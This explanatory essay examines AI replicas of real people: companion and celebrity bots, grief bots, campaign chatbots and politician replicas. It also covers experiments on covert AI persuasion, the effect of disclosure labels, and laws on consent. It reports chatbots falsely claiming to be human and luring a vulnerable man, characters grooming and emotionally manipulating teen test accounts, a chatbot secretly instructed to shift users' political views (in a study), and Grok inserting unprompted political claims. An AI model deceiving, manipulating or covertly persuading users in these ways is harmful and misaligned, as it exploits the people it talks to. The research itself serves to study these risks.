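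The transcript is about a thousand words long, too short for the slow growth of trust that Kirk and colleagues measured. The chatbot's false claim to be real seems to have mattered more, at least to a man whose illness made him easy to deceive. His daughter thought he probably wouldn't have gone without it. There is also no sign that Jenner's fame influenced him. Horwitz couldn't establish how the man came across Billie, and the man wouldn't have learned of the connection to Jenner from her name or picture.

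The case is relevant to other people even though he was vulnerable. Four months later, the same character was still proposing dates, and it invited a Reuters reporter to a real rooftop bar near Penn Station in Manhattan. A healthy user who went would probably find nobody there and feel foolish, but an operator can't assume that every user is healthy.

### Celebrity voices and teenage accounts

For ParentsTogether Action's *Darling, Please Come Back Soon* (2025), adults opened Character.AI accounts for five invented children aged 12 to 15 and talked with 50 popular characters for about 50 hours. They counted 669 harmful replies, or one every four and a half minutes. The largest group, 296, involved grooming or sexual exploitation. Another 173 involved emotional manipulation, such as claiming to be human, demanding more of the child's time and claiming to feel abandoned.

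Only about a dozen of the 50 characters represented real people. The totals therefore mostly describe fictional heroes, boyfriends and a homework helper, but the replicas contributed to them. A replica of the American football player Patrick Mahomes offered cannabis sweets to a "15-year-old" and said it was "definitely understandable" that the boy's father wanted to shoot up the factory that had sacked him. ParentsTogether Action also cites a replica of the singer Chappell Roan that explained to a "14-year-old" why a romance between them was fine. Some celebrity characters closely imitated the stars' real voices, and it was unclear whether the stars had agreed to this.

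What the chatbots wrote in these tests is damning enough for a service that admitted 13-year-olds. But the tests can't show how often real children had such conversations, because the testers sometimes raised the sensitive subjects themselves. They also don't show whether a child would have followed the advice, or followed it more readily from the Mahomes chatbot than from the homework helper. The researchers could observe only their own reactions. They all felt some compulsion to continue longer than they intended, and when they took breaks, many characters sent messages urging them to return.

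Children have come to harm after using Character.AI, though the best-known case didn't involve a replica of a real person. A mother in Florida sued the company over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, alleging that a chatbot modelled on a *Game of Thrones* character had caused it. People can evidently become very attached to a fictional character. Fortune (2025) reported that the company announced in October 2025 that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November.

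### Replicas of the dead

A replica of a dead relative builds on a relationship that was mutual. Replika grew out of a chatbot that its founder, Eugenia Kuyda, made from a dead friend's messages. Mourners may want to hear a familiar turn of phrase again, ask a question they never asked, or say something they left unsaid. Jack Manning, whose sister died more than ten years ago, spent years with his family on "bake sales and 5Ks" to fund a memorial to her. He told CBS News he had thought technology could surely help.

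In *Designing Conversations with the Dead*, Manning, Sullivan and colleagues (2026) had 16 people each spend about 20 minutes with a chatbot that spoke as the dead person ("I miss you") and another 20 with one that spoke about the person ("Jenny's favorite flower was the tulip"). Most preferred the first kind, which felt more immediate, but it also made them worry about coming to rely on it. The second kind helped some people feel steadier by keeping some distance, while others talked to the narrator as if it were the person.

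These mourners cared most that the chatbot felt right, and its tone, vocabulary and rhythm mattered more to them than its factual accuracy. This helped, because the model had only a short description of each person. But it may also leave mourners open to influence. If a grandson accepts a replica because it calls him by the right pet name, he may not ask whether his grandmother would have held the next opinion it expresses. The study didn't test this, and a mourner who knew her well might object at once.

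The participants also weren't in the situation that most worries critics. Ten of the 16 had chosen a grandparent, and only two had lost the person within the past year. All were willing to try such a system, and a researcher checked every reply before sending it. A widow using a commercial service on her own a month after the funeral could react very differently.

In 2024, Cambridge researchers Tomasz Hollanek and Katarzyna Nowaczyk-Basińska described how a company might exploit a mourner. In one scenario, a woman uses a free trial of an imaginary service to make a replica of her grandmother. When the trial ends, the replica starts to slip in advertisements, and suggests in the grandmother's manner that she order a meal from a delivery company. The scenario is hypothetical, but it's plausible because companies have a real incentive to do this and advertising depends heavily on who is speaking.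 The advertisements might also fail, since they could sharply remind the mourner that the replica isn't her grandmother.

Political campaigners have already used imitations of dead people. In February 2024 two American gun-control groups launched The Shotline, which called members of Congress with messages in the cloned voices of people who had been shot dead. One was Joaquin Oliver, who was 17 when a gunman killed him at his school in Parkland, Florida, in 2018. Those messages were recordings, but in August 2025 his parents let the journalist Jim Acosta interview a replica of him that could answer questions. When Acosta asked what should be done about gun violence, the replica recommended stronger gun laws, mental health support and community engagement.

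The replica was authorised and openly persuasive. Any chatbot could have made the same argument. Its force came from the boy's face and voice, and from the awkwardness of contradicting a murdered teenager in front of his parents. His parents could reply that he has a better claim than most people to be heard, and that they know better than anyone what he would have said. But he can't correct the replica if they are wrong, or change his mind as he might have when he got older. Nobody appears to have measured whether the replica influenced any viewer or legislator.

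## How much persuasion happens in ordinary use?

A replica can influence only the people who talk to it. Suppose 100 of a city's 100,000 voters talk to a very persuasive chatbot, and 21 of them change their minds. An advertisement that reaches half the voters and changes one mind in a thousand would win over 50. Total influence is the number of people exposed multiplied by the average effect on each, and most chatbot experiments measure only the effect. Researchers pay participants to have the conversation, so hardly anybody declines it or changes the subject.

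Experiments could also underestimate how much chatbots persuade people in ordinary use. People may trust a chatbot they have used for weeks more than one they meet in a survey, and it has many chances to persuade them.

### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested both possibilities at once. They built a chatbot service with web search and a voice mode, and emailed invitations to 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. About 4,400 enrolled. For the first four weeks, participants got used to the service by doing tasks such as planning trips and checking political claims. Their average trust in it rose slightly, from 3.27 to 3.42 out of 5.

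The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups for eight weeks. One group of 1,422 used a version of the chatbot with secret instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone with no conditions. If they had no view, the researchers picked a side at random. The chatbot was to raise the policy at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two, and only when the conversation had turned to something related, such as jobs or taxes.

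The other two groups used the ordinary version. At the end, one of these groups (632 people) had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view, while everyone else chatted about autumn. All participants earned $4 for each week they had at least ten conversations.

Velez and colleagues chose basic income because they expected it to be an easy topic for covert persuasion. Few Americans have firm opinions about it, politicians from both parties have supported similar ideas, and it is relevant to many everyday conversations about money.

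| | Eight weeks, covert | One conversation, overt |
|---|---|---|
| Effect in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Effect on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Effect on support for $1,500 a month (percentage points) | 1 | 21 |
| Typical number of words about basic income in a conversation | 54 | 212 |

The overt conversation had about ten times the effect of the covert campaign. The covert effect is also uncertain, since its margin of error just reaches zero. On the question about $1,500 a month, the true covert effect could plausibly range from a 1.6-point shift away from the campaign's position to a 3.7-point shift toward it.

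### Where the rest of the effect went

The covert chatbot had few chances to argue. After five weeks, only a third of its users had seen it mention basic income. The researchers then added an economics story to the service's daily news digest and put suggested questions about money on its home page. By the end, 60 per cent of users had seen a mention, but only 44 per cent had seen the chatbot clearly argue its assigned side. It brought up the policy in about 3.4 per cent of conversations.

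Lack of exposure explains only part of the tenfold gap. When Velez and colleagues adjusted for the people who never heard the argument, the estimated effect on those who did was 0.068 standard deviations, double the overall figure but still less than a fifth of the overt effect. Timing probably explains some of the rest. Among people whose chats had offered an opening for the subject in the day before the final survey, the adjusted estimate was 0.14. These people weren't a random sample, but the pattern is what one would expect if the effect of a passing remark about basic income fades within days. The remaining difference may be because the covert chatbot said only a sentence or two, which left no room for the many facts that seem to make chatbots persuasive.

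The comparison favors the overt conversation, because the researchers measured its effect immediately afterward. They had planned another survey four weeks later but cancelled it because the covert effect was so small. If the overt effect faded as fast as GPT-4o's did in the 2025 Science study, it would fall to about 0.14 standard deviations within a month, around four times the covert effect.

Weekly surveys found no sign that repeated visits built up an effect. But the average user heard the chatbot argue its side only about 1.2 times in eight weeks, so the experiment is weak evidence about a replica that discusses the same subject with someone every evening. People whose earlier chats suggested more openings for the argument heard it more than twice as often as those with the fewest, and they were no more persuaded. However, they still heard only about two brief arguments instead of one.

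Even though the chatbot was restrained, users in the covert group were slightly more likely to say that the service was biased and trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. The differences were around 0.13 points on five-point scales, and the group didn't use the service less during the experiment.

Velez and colleagues therefore think that a company with a political aim faces a dilemma. A subtle chatbot will persuade few people, but one that raises politics more often or more forcefully may be caught. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, conspicuously inserted claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. The researchers conclude that survey experiments probably exaggerate the danger that chatbots pose to democracies, but add that even a small covert effect could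 matter in a close election.

Political conversations also seem to be rare outside experiments. Velez and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis of 250,000 American conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026, shortly before the midterm elections. Less than 6 per cent involved politics, public policy or social issues of any kind, about 0.5 per cent were about elections or voting, and about one in 10,000 asked for a recommendation on how to vote.

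### Would a replica have more openings?

People come to a replica of an expert for that person's opinions, so the conversation often starts on the subject where the replica could persuade them. With an ordinary assistant, that subject has to come up first. Someone who opens Digital Ray, Ray Dalio's replica, probably already wants to discuss the economy. The replica could then play down the risk of a debt crisis at length while answering the user's question.

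Before the main study, Velez and colleagues ran a smaller experiment on the same service, in which they paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot. For a randomly chosen half, the chatbot had secret instructions to argue that social media is good for mental health, while it gave the others a balanced account. Afterwards, the first group's opinions of social media were 0.17 standard deviations more favourable than the second group's, about five times the effect of the basic-income campaign. Three weeks later the difference was 0.10, and by nine weeks it had shrunk to 0.03, too small to distinguish from zero.

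The chatbot hid its aim in both experiments, so secrecy alone doesn't explain why the main campaign was weak. The chatbot was much more effective when people were there to discuss the subject. A user who asks Digital Ray about debt is more like these participants than like someone who gets a sentence about basic income while planning a trip.

The assistant also had no famous name, and its users hadn't sought out anyone's opinion. People who trusted the service more before the eight weeks began showed a larger effect (0.060 standard deviations against 0.021), but the difference could easily be due to chance. A fan may trust a replica far more than these participants trusted a university's chatbot. Participants also knew they were in a study and might encounter persuasive information, which could have made them wary.

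The experiment also overstates how persuasive a replica would be in many political uses. It covered one policy on which opinions were easy to change, and the researchers paid people to keep chatting. A replica that tried to influence a presidential vote would probably be less persuasive.

The main result is most relevant to replicas when the operator's aim is unrelated to the source person's field. For example, people ask the replica of the relationship coach Matthew Hussey about their love lives. An operator who wanted it to promote a tax policy would have to wait for a chance to bring it up, as Velez and colleagues' chatbot did, and the user might find the interruption even stranger.

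### The price of a conversation

An earlier paper that Joshua Kalla also worked on, *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, draws on the political scientist John Zaller's division of persuasion into two steps: a voter must first receive a message and then accept it. The researchers used survey experiments to measure acceptance and advertising costs to estimate the cost of getting voters to receive a message.

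Their first experiment was the one with 5,198 people in which the chatbot sometimes claimed to be human. Other participants watched a three-minute video of a teacher who, like the chatbot, supported lower college tuition for illegal immigrants, and a comparison group watched an unrelated video. The chatbot and the teacher each raised support by about 13 percentage points at first, an effect that had shrunk to about 5 points a month later. In a second experiment, with 5,267 people, a chatbot was no more persuasive overall than real campaign advertisements on immigration, transgender rights and the minimum wage.

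The researchers then paid for ads on Meta's platforms inviting people to chat with the bot. Each conversation cost $3.68, including the computing. If one conversation in 20 produces a lasting change of mind, in line with the 5-point effect, that comes to $3.68/0.05, or about $74 per persuaded voter. Offering people a dollar to chat reduced this to $53, and recruiting them through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, reduced it to $48. The researchers estimated that ordinary video advertising would cost $100 per persuaded voter.

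Chatbots look cheaper than advertisements only because of how the researchers discounted the advertisements. Viewers in a survey have to pay attention, so an advertisement will work less well on YouTube. The researchers asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of an advertisement's effect in a survey would remain on YouTube. The answers ranged from 1 to 60 per cent, with a median of 14. The researchers used the lowest, 1 per cent, but assumed that the chatbot would keep 100 per cent of its effect.

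At the median answer, the advertisement would cost about $7 per persuaded voter instead of $100. If it kept slightly more than 2 per cent of its effect, it would be cheaper than even the chatbot at $48 per persuaded voter. If both methods lost the same share of their effect, advertisements would be roughly 50 to 75 times cheaper, because showing one costs about 5 cents and starting a conversation costs a few dollars.

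Discounting chatbots less seems reasonable, because someone who chooses to reply is presumably paying attention, while someone waiting for a video to start may be looking elsewhere. But the researchers found that people who chatted through Prolific seemed more willing to engage than those who came from Meta's advertisements, so 100 per cent is probably too generous. Better models help, but not enough to close a gap of that size. The newer chatbots that Chen and colleagues tested were about one and a half times as persuasive as a campaign video on the tuition question, which would reduce the cost of each persuaded voter by about a third.

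The chatbot was also hard to scale up. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement offering a dollar, 73 (0.9 per cent) sent the chatbot at least two messages. Prolific had about 110,000 active American users, so even a campaign that reached all of them would have gained an estimated 5,500 votes nationwide.

### Campaigns that text back

In spring 2026, an American campaign group got almost the same response rate from a far larger audience. Defend Our Courts wanted the liberal judge Chris Taylor to win a seat on Wisconsin's Supreme Court, and hired Convos, a company whose chatbots answer voters' text messages. According to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026), the group texted more than 1.1 million people it had identified as undecided, and over 10,000 replied, also about 0.9 per cent.

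Taylor won easily, but nobody seems to have compared the voters who got the texts with similar voters who didn't, so her victory doesn't show whether the chatbot persuaded anyone. Her margin was also too large for a few thousand votes to have changed the result.

Another company reports similar figures. In NPR's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*, Marty Santalucia of Vector Political said his company had sent 2.5 million texts in 2026 and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or one for every 80 to 125 texts. He also said that 5 to 10 per cent of people respond, and that 10 to 20 per cent of those exchange ten or more texts. If both statements are right, most replies never become conversations, and many of those replies may be requests to stop.

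All these figures come from people who sell or pay for the technology and have little reason to understate them. The rate of about 1 per cent for campaigns that send unsolicited texts is therefore more likely to be too high than too low.

By July 2026, Convos had signed up about half of the 100 campaigns it hoped to work with that year. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in strongly Republican West Virginia, used AI texts in his campaign. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, published in October, reports that he calls himself "personally pretty against AI" and has drafted a proposal to block data centres that local people don't want. He said that using the chatbots was probably the most complicated decision of his campaign, and that the aim was for people to feel "seen and listened to".

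Campaigns may gain from these conversations even if nobody changes their mind. The chatbots record which subjects worry voters, and the campaign can use this to write its next advertisement, which reaches people who would never answer a text. Tom Carroll, a co-founder of Convos, told Deseret News that his company gives campaigns detailed information on the questions and frustrations that come up most often.

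A chatbot can campaign for a politician without being a replica of them. Convos builds its chatbots from material such as a candidate's biography, policies and events, according to Campaigns & Elections' *A Startup Wants Voters to Text With an AI Agent*. In Wisconsin, that material included Taylor's voting history. But the chatbot introduced itself as "a virtual assistant" rather than as Taylor, and offered to answer questions about her record. It was used by an outside group that her campaign said it couldn't control.

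NPR reports that other companies go further and train chatbots to sound like the candidate. If such a chatbot also speaks as "I", it is a replica, and a voter who doesn't see a disclosure could believe that the candidate is typing. Nathan Rifkin, who runs a rival texting company for progressive groups, pointed out that people can lead a chatbot into saying horrific things, which would then be in the candidate's voice.

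### Replicas of politicians

Some politicians have openly offered replicas of themselves. A fundraising group allied with Francis Suarez, then mayor of Miami, made one for his campaign for the 2024 Republican presidential nomination. It answered voters' questions using his face and voice. Fox News' *2024 candidate Francis Suarez gets an AI doppelganger* reports that his allies hoped it might one day give media interviews. In April 2026 Clark Dean, a Republican candidate for governor of Georgia, launched the "Dean Machine", trained on his own words and policies. Anyone could question it without logging in, according to BriefGlance's *Georgia's 'Dean Machine'* (2026).

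Mark Sewards, a Labour member of the British Parliament, had a less political reason. He received more than 6,000 messages in his first three months and told the BBC that one person couldn't answer them all (Miller, *Mark Sewards, a British politician made an AI clone of himself*). In August 2025 he unveiled a replica to answer questions and help his constituents at any hour (Min, 2025, *A British politician turned himself into an AI chatbot*). The replica provoked an outcry. People expect this service from their representative in person, so Sewards had the same problem as Lou Shipley, the Harvard lecturer whose students wanted to meet him and not his replica.

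These are all authorised replicas that speak as a particular politician. Audience figures are hard to find, but the likely users are supporters, journalists and people who enjoy trying to make a chatbot say something foolish. Campaigns most want to reach undecided voters with little interest in politics, who are also the least likely to look for the Dean Machine. Velez and colleagues similarly argue that the people who bring up politics with general chatbots are probably the most engaged, and that their opinions are usually the hardest to change.

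A replica can also represent an opponent. In 2024 Bentley Hensel, an independent candidate for Congress in Virginia, wanted another debate with the incumbent, Don Beyer. Beyer declined, so Hensel used OpenAI's technology to make "DonBot", which drew on Beyer's websites, press releases and campaign finance data. Gizmodo's *Congressman Refuses to Debate, so His Opponent Is Using an AI Stand-In* reports that DonBot gave mostly straightforward answers when Reuters tested it, but said that Beyer hadn't endorsed anyone for president, when he had endorsed Kamala Harris. Two of Beyer's challengers debated an AI version of him that October, according to Schneier on Security's *AI and the Future of American Politics*.

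DonBot produced new answers to new questions in Beyer's place, so it was a replica, and he had not authorised it. Hensel said he wanted it to be accurate, but a rival has an incentive to tolerate errors that make the incumbent look bad. The endorsement was easy to check, but a slightly weak defence of Beyer's record would be much harder to identify as a mistake.

A year later John Reid, the Republican candidate for lieutenant governor of Virginia, released a video of himself debating an AI version of his opponent, Ghazala Hashmi, who had declined to debate him. It ran for nearly 43 minutes, according to *Reid debates AI version of Hashmi after real one refuses* (Guerra, 2025). Semafor's *Virginia AI debate highlights new political tactics* (2025) reports that Reid's team put together her answers from her public comments and the AI supplied the voice. Viewers couldn't ask Hashmi's likeness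 anything, so the video was closer to a deepfake than to a chatbot replica.

The debate opened with text saying that Reid would be responding to Hashmi's published positions and that AI had copied her voice, according to Mediaite's *GOP Candidate in Virginia Debates AI Version of His Democratic Opponent*. The AI Hashmi's words may therefore have been more faithful than DonBot's, but Reid's side still chose which of her statements to use and could prepare an answer to each.

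Far more people probably heard about these two imitations through news reports than encountered them directly. Readers learned that Beyer and Hashmi had refused to debate, which was presumably the main point their opponents wanted to make. Influence has to be calculated differently in that case, because a replica can affect people who never talk to it.

### A reach calculation

The results from Wisconsin and from Velez and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how many minds a texting campaign could change. If a campaign texts 1.1 million people and 1 per cent of them have a conversation, that makes 11,000 conversations. If each has the same effect as the overt conversation about basic income, 21 per cent of those people, or 2,310, would change sides. This is about one in every 476 people texted.

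The 21-point figure is a generous upper bound, because researchers measured it immediately after the conversation, among paid participants who stayed to the end, on a subject where few people had firm opinions. If the effect were instead the 5 points that remained after a month in the tuition experiment, the campaign would change 550 minds.

Suppose a celebrity with 1.1 million followers launches a replica, and 10 per cent of them choose to chat with it. The 10 per cent is invented. The table also includes a rate of 3 per cent, which is roughly the largest share of Lenny Rachitsky's subscribers that his replica could reach in a year.

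| Scenario | Share who converse | Effect (percentage points) | Minds changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign texts strangers | 1% | 21 | 2,310 |
| Celebrity's fans discuss the policy | 10% | 21 | 23,100 |
| Same, at Rachitsky's maximum rate | 3% | 21 | 6,930 |
| Celebrity's fans discuss other things | 10% | 1 | 1,100 |

The first two rows have the same audience and the same effect per conversation. The celebrity changes ten times as many minds only because ten times as many people choose to talk. The campaign couldn't make up this difference with a better chatbot, because even if it persuaded everyone who replied, it would change 11,000 minds, less than half of the celebrity's total.

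In the last row, just as many fans talk to the replica, but they want to discuss films or their own problems, so it can only slip the policy into those conversations. The 1-point effect from the covert experiment then applies, which already allows for the many users who never heard the argument, and the celebrity does worse than the campaign. An operator therefore needs fans who will talk to the replica about the right subject. This is easy for a financial expert whose replica discusses debt, but it may be the hardest part for a pop singer whose replica is supposed to promote a tax policy.

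The celebrity's name might also make each conversation more or less persuasive, but this has less room to change the total effect than participation does. Raising participation from 1 to 10 per cent multiplies the total by ten, while a 21-point effect per conversation can't increase fivefold, because everyone would have changed their mind at 100 points.

The calculation assumes that none of the fans already agree with the celebrity. Velez and colleagues' chatbot argued against people's existing views, but fans may have chosen the celebrity partly because they share the celebrity's opinions. If half of them already agreed about the policy, the 23,100 would fall to 11,550. Defend Our Courts texted only people in Wisconsin, where the election was, but fans may live anywhere, so a celebrity could persuade thousands of people abroad without gaining any votes. Where fans live wouldn't matter if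 the celebrity were selling an online course.

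## Do disclosure, consent rules and platform safeguards protect people?

Most rules that apply to replicas require either disclosure, so that users know they are talking to a machine, or consent from the person being imitated. Researchers have tested disclosure many times, and their results seem to conflict. Consent rules are harder to test, but their wording shows that they usually don't protect the person talking to the replica.

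### How much a label matters

The largest effect of disclosure comes from a sales experiment that predates ChatGPT. In *Machines vs. Humans*, Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned more than 6,200 people to receive a sales call from a chatbot or a human. They were customers of a financial services company, according to INFORMS's *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Sales by Four Times*. Chatbots that didn't disclose they were bots sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. Disclosing this before the conversation cut purchases by more than 79.7 per cent. Customers who knew they were talking to a bot were curt and thought it less knowledgeable and less empathetic.

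In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a policy, such as importing medicines or paying college athletes. Some people were told that an expert AI model wrote it, some that a human policy expert did, and some were told nothing about the author. The messages raised support by an average of 9.7 points out of 100. The AI label made a difference of 0.1 points compared with no label, with a margin of error of just under 2 points either way. Even at the edge of that margin, the label would have removed less than a fifth of the effect, whereas disclosure in the sales calls removed four-fifths.

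Several differences between the experiments could explain this. The calls followed a tight script, so customers could judge little besides their impression of the caller, while the policy messages consisted of evidence that readers could assess for themselves. Gallegos and colleagues had also corrected the messages' factual errors by hand. Their label, "expert AI model", was flattering, and a plain "AI-generated" might have put more people off. Customers could also hang up, while survey participants were paid to read to the end, but Luo and colleagues report that their result holds after accounting for hang-ups, so people leaving early can't fully explain the difference.

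The study's date probably matters too, because customers with more experience of AI reacted less badly to the disclosure even in 2019, and far more people have that experience now. The 79.7 per cent figure is therefore a poor guide to how a label would affect Digital Ray, whose users come to talk to a chatbot. However, in the study by Gallegos and colleagues, older people responded about 3 points less to the AI label than to the human one, so familiarity with AI may not have spread evenly across age groups.

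Some studies find that people respond less favorably to AI when its involvement is disclosed. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* describes an experiment in which people rated arguments as less persuasive when they were labeled as written by an AI, especially compared with arguments attributed to a human expert. These ratings don't show whether people changed their minds. In another study it covers, learning that advice came from an AI lowered people's opinion of the AI's competence but didn't change whether they intended to use or share the advice. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* reports stronger evidence from 554 people who discussed COVID-19 conspiracy theories with a language model. Belief in the theories fell more among those who thought they were talking to a human.

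Labels seem to work better on pictures than on written arguments. *Labeling AI-generated media online* reports two experiments in which a label on an AI-generated image lowered belief in its central claim by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations. That makes sense, because an argument for importing medicines is equally good whoever wrote it, but a picture of a flooded street is evidence of a flood only if it is a real photograph. A replica produces both arguments and testimony. The label shouldn't matter much when Digital Ray gives reasons why a debt crisis is avoidable, but it should matter a great deal if the replica adds "I have studied this for forty years".

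### Labels on fake speeches and confessions

Tenhundfeld, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *Deepfake Labels Restore Reality, Especially for Those Who Dislike the Speaker*, tested whether people remember how a video was labelled. They showed 204 people 51 short clips of Joe Biden, each labelled "actual video" or "Deepfake". The fake statements ranged from plausible ideas, such as wearing masks until 2023, to the view that nobody should own any gun but a musket. Participants later remembered the label correctly for 94 per cent of the fakes and 84 per cent of the real clips.

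This is encouraging, but the study had no group without labels, and it tested people in the same session as the videos. People also did worse if they found the fake statements more believable. The *Question Time* experiment showed that a replica's errors tend to be believable, so users may have more trouble distinguishing them from what the source person really said. The people who disliked Biden were the best at remembering which clips were fake, but a replica's users are more likely to be fans of the person it imitates.

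A fake can also affect people who remember that it is fake. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, made a video in which an invented local official admits taking a bribe. In one version an actor speaks the lines, and in the other the researchers replaced his face with another man's. Before watching, some viewers read a general warning that deepfakes exist, and others read a warning that this video was a deepfake. The table shows the share who judged the official guilty because of the video.

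| Warning before the video | Fake video | Real video |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.5% | 89.7% |
| Deepfakes exist | 62.5% | 82.1% |
| This video is a deepfake | 47.1% | 65.8% |

Only about 10 per cent of people who couldn't hear the confession judged him guilty because of the video, so the specific warning removed roughly half of the fake's influence. Of the viewers who had read either warning and agreed that the video was fake, 45 per cent still relied on it. A later experiment with a vegan influencer who confesses to eating a burger had similar results.

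The groups were small, with 34 to 48 people each, and the set-up was odd because the official existed only in the story. Viewers had no other information about him, and some may have treated the confession as a clue they were meant to use. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge this. But PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations* reports on an experiment in two countries in which most viewers recognised the fakes, and the politicians' reputations still suffered.

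The right-hand column of the table shows that warnings can also lead people to disregard true statements. About a quarter of the people who would otherwise have believed a real confession disregarded it when it carried a false warning. A politician whose authorised replica says something embarrassing could exploit this by blaming the software, even if the replica described his views accurately.

### What "this is an AI" leaves out

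A deepfake label and an AI label give people different information. A deepfake label on a statement attributed to Biden means that he never said it. On an authorised replica of Dalio, an AI label means that a machine composed the words, which Dalio may or may not agree with. The AI label doesn't show who runs the replica, whether the person it imitates approved it, or who pays for its recommendations.

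Everyone who used Velez and colleagues' covert chatbot knew it was an AI but didn't know its purpose, so labeling it as an AI would have given them no new information.

A more useful label might read, "The singer approved this replica. A cosmetics company pays for it." Even this might not protect people much. Hause Lin and colleagues told voters that their chatbot would try to persuade them, and the chatbot still shifted their views. But a user who knows that a cosmetics company is paying can at least compare prices or ask someone the company doesn't pay.

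Timing is another weakness of disclosure. Luo and colleagues found that revealing the chatbot later in the call reduced the loss of sales. A seller who can choose when to disclose will presumably wait until the customer has warmed to the voice.

Labelling some replicas could also make unlabelled ones more convincing. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* describes earlier research on fact-checks, in which labelling only some false stories made the unlabelled ones seem truer. If users learn to expect a label on every replica, they may more easily mistake an unlabelled one for the real person.

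### Rights for the person being copied

In the United States, people imitated by replicas rely mainly on the right of publicity, which lets them control commercial use of their name and likeness. This right varies by state. Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, extended the state's protection to voices. In California, heirs can claim at least $10,000 from someone who puts an unauthorised digital replica of a dead person in a film or recording, but only if that person's voice or likeness had commercial value, which probably excludes most ordinary people. The US Copyright Office recommended a federal law in July 2024.

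The leading proposal is the *NO FAKES Act of 2026*, a Senate bill with sponsors from both parties. It would give everyone, famous or not, a property right in digital replicas of their voice and visual likeness. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on 18 June 2026, as Senator Marsha Blackburn's office announced in *Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes* (2026). The committee replaced the bill's text but kept its definition of a digital replica. The details below come from the version the sponsors introduced in May.

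That version would have helped someone like Caryn Marjorie, whose replica began sexual role-play she never wanted. A licence to make a replica of a living person would last no more than ten years. It would be valid only if the person or their representative had signed it and it contained "a reasonably specific description of the intended uses". A company with a licence for friendly conversation would have trouble arguing that it covered sexual role-play.

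After a death, the right passes to the heirs for ten years. They can renew it for five years at a time, up to 70 years after the death, but only if they show that they authorised public use of the voice or likeness in the previous two years. The parents of Joaquin Oliver, who was killed in February 2018, would hold the right until February 2028, and could keep it longer only by continuing to use his voice or face in public. The rule favours families who use a replica publicly over families who would rather not. It would also not restrict Delphi's replicas of Lincoln, Joan of Arc and Albert Einstein, because even Einstein, the most recent of the three to die, died in April 1955, more than 70 years ago.

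Unlike many disclosure rules, the bill wouldn't let someone who released an unauthorised replica defend it by pointing to a disclaimer that it was unauthorised or made with AI. This seems right for the person being copied, since a replica that feeds a stalker's fantasy about a singer may endanger the singer just as much when it is labelled.

However, the bill defines a digital replica as a "highly realistic electronic representation" of someone's voice or visual likeness. That excludes text-only chatbots, no matter how well they imitate a person's opinions and turns of phrase. Lennybot in text mode would not need Lenny Rachitsky's permission. This is a large gap, because text replicas are the cheapest to make and text is where chatbots have shown the greatest advantage over human persuaders.

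The bill also gives the user no rights. Those who can sue are the source person or whoever holds their rights, a child's parents and, for recording artists, their record company. A fan who lost her savings to an unauthorised replica could not sue under the bill, and would have to rely on the star or another of these parties to do so.

In 2025 the Danish government proposed a comparable right under copyright law. It would let people demand the removal of realistic digital imitations of their face or voice, and it too was designed to protect the person imitated.

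### Parody and free speech

Senator Ted Cruz had voted for the NO FAKES bill in committee, but he blocked it on 30 September 2026, when Blackburn tried to pass it by a procedure that any one senator can stop. According to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026), he argued that the bill might cover satire like The Onion's, or the AI-generated images and videos that Donald Trump shares. Blackburn replied that it did not threaten anyone's free speech. Chris Coons, the Democrat who introduced the bill, called it "the most baked, ready-to-go AI-related bill there is".

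The May text addresses Cruz's concern by exempting replicas in news reports and documentaries, and those used for "bona fide commentary, criticism, scholarship, satire, or parody", unless they are sexually explicit. Under these exemptions, a court would probably find in favour of The Onion.

The stronger objection is that most disputes would never reach a court. Once a platform received a complaint, it would have to remove the material as soon as was feasible or risk damages. A parodist who wanted it restored would have to sign a notarized statement under penalty of perjury and wait at least 14 days, which is a long time in an election campaign. Few people would go through this to restore a parody, and those who mock the powerful may have good reasons for staying anonymous.

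The sponsors anticipated some of this by making anyone who knowingly files a false complaint owe at least $25,000. A false complaint would count as knowing if the sender hadn't considered the parody exemption in good faith. The penalty should deter a celebrity's lawyers from sending thousands of complaints, though a parodist would have to sue to collect it. The exemption seems adequate, but the removal process seems too one-sided. Letting labelled political satire stay up until a court has reviewed it would meet much of the objection. It wouldn't protect the flirtatious Taylor Swift bots on Meta's platforms, since they were hardly satire.

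Courts have taken the free-speech objection seriously. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down a California law against deceptive election deepfakes, in a case brought by the maker of a parody video of Kamala Harris.

### Rules for the person in the conversation

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to banning manipulation itself. Since February 2025, Article 5 has prohibited AI systems that use "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" to distort people's behaviour, whether or not the person being replicated consented. But the ban applies only if the system appreciably impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, "significant harm". It would cover a replica that courts a widow until she hands over her savings, but almost certainly not a companion chatbot that persuades users to stay another 82 seconds.

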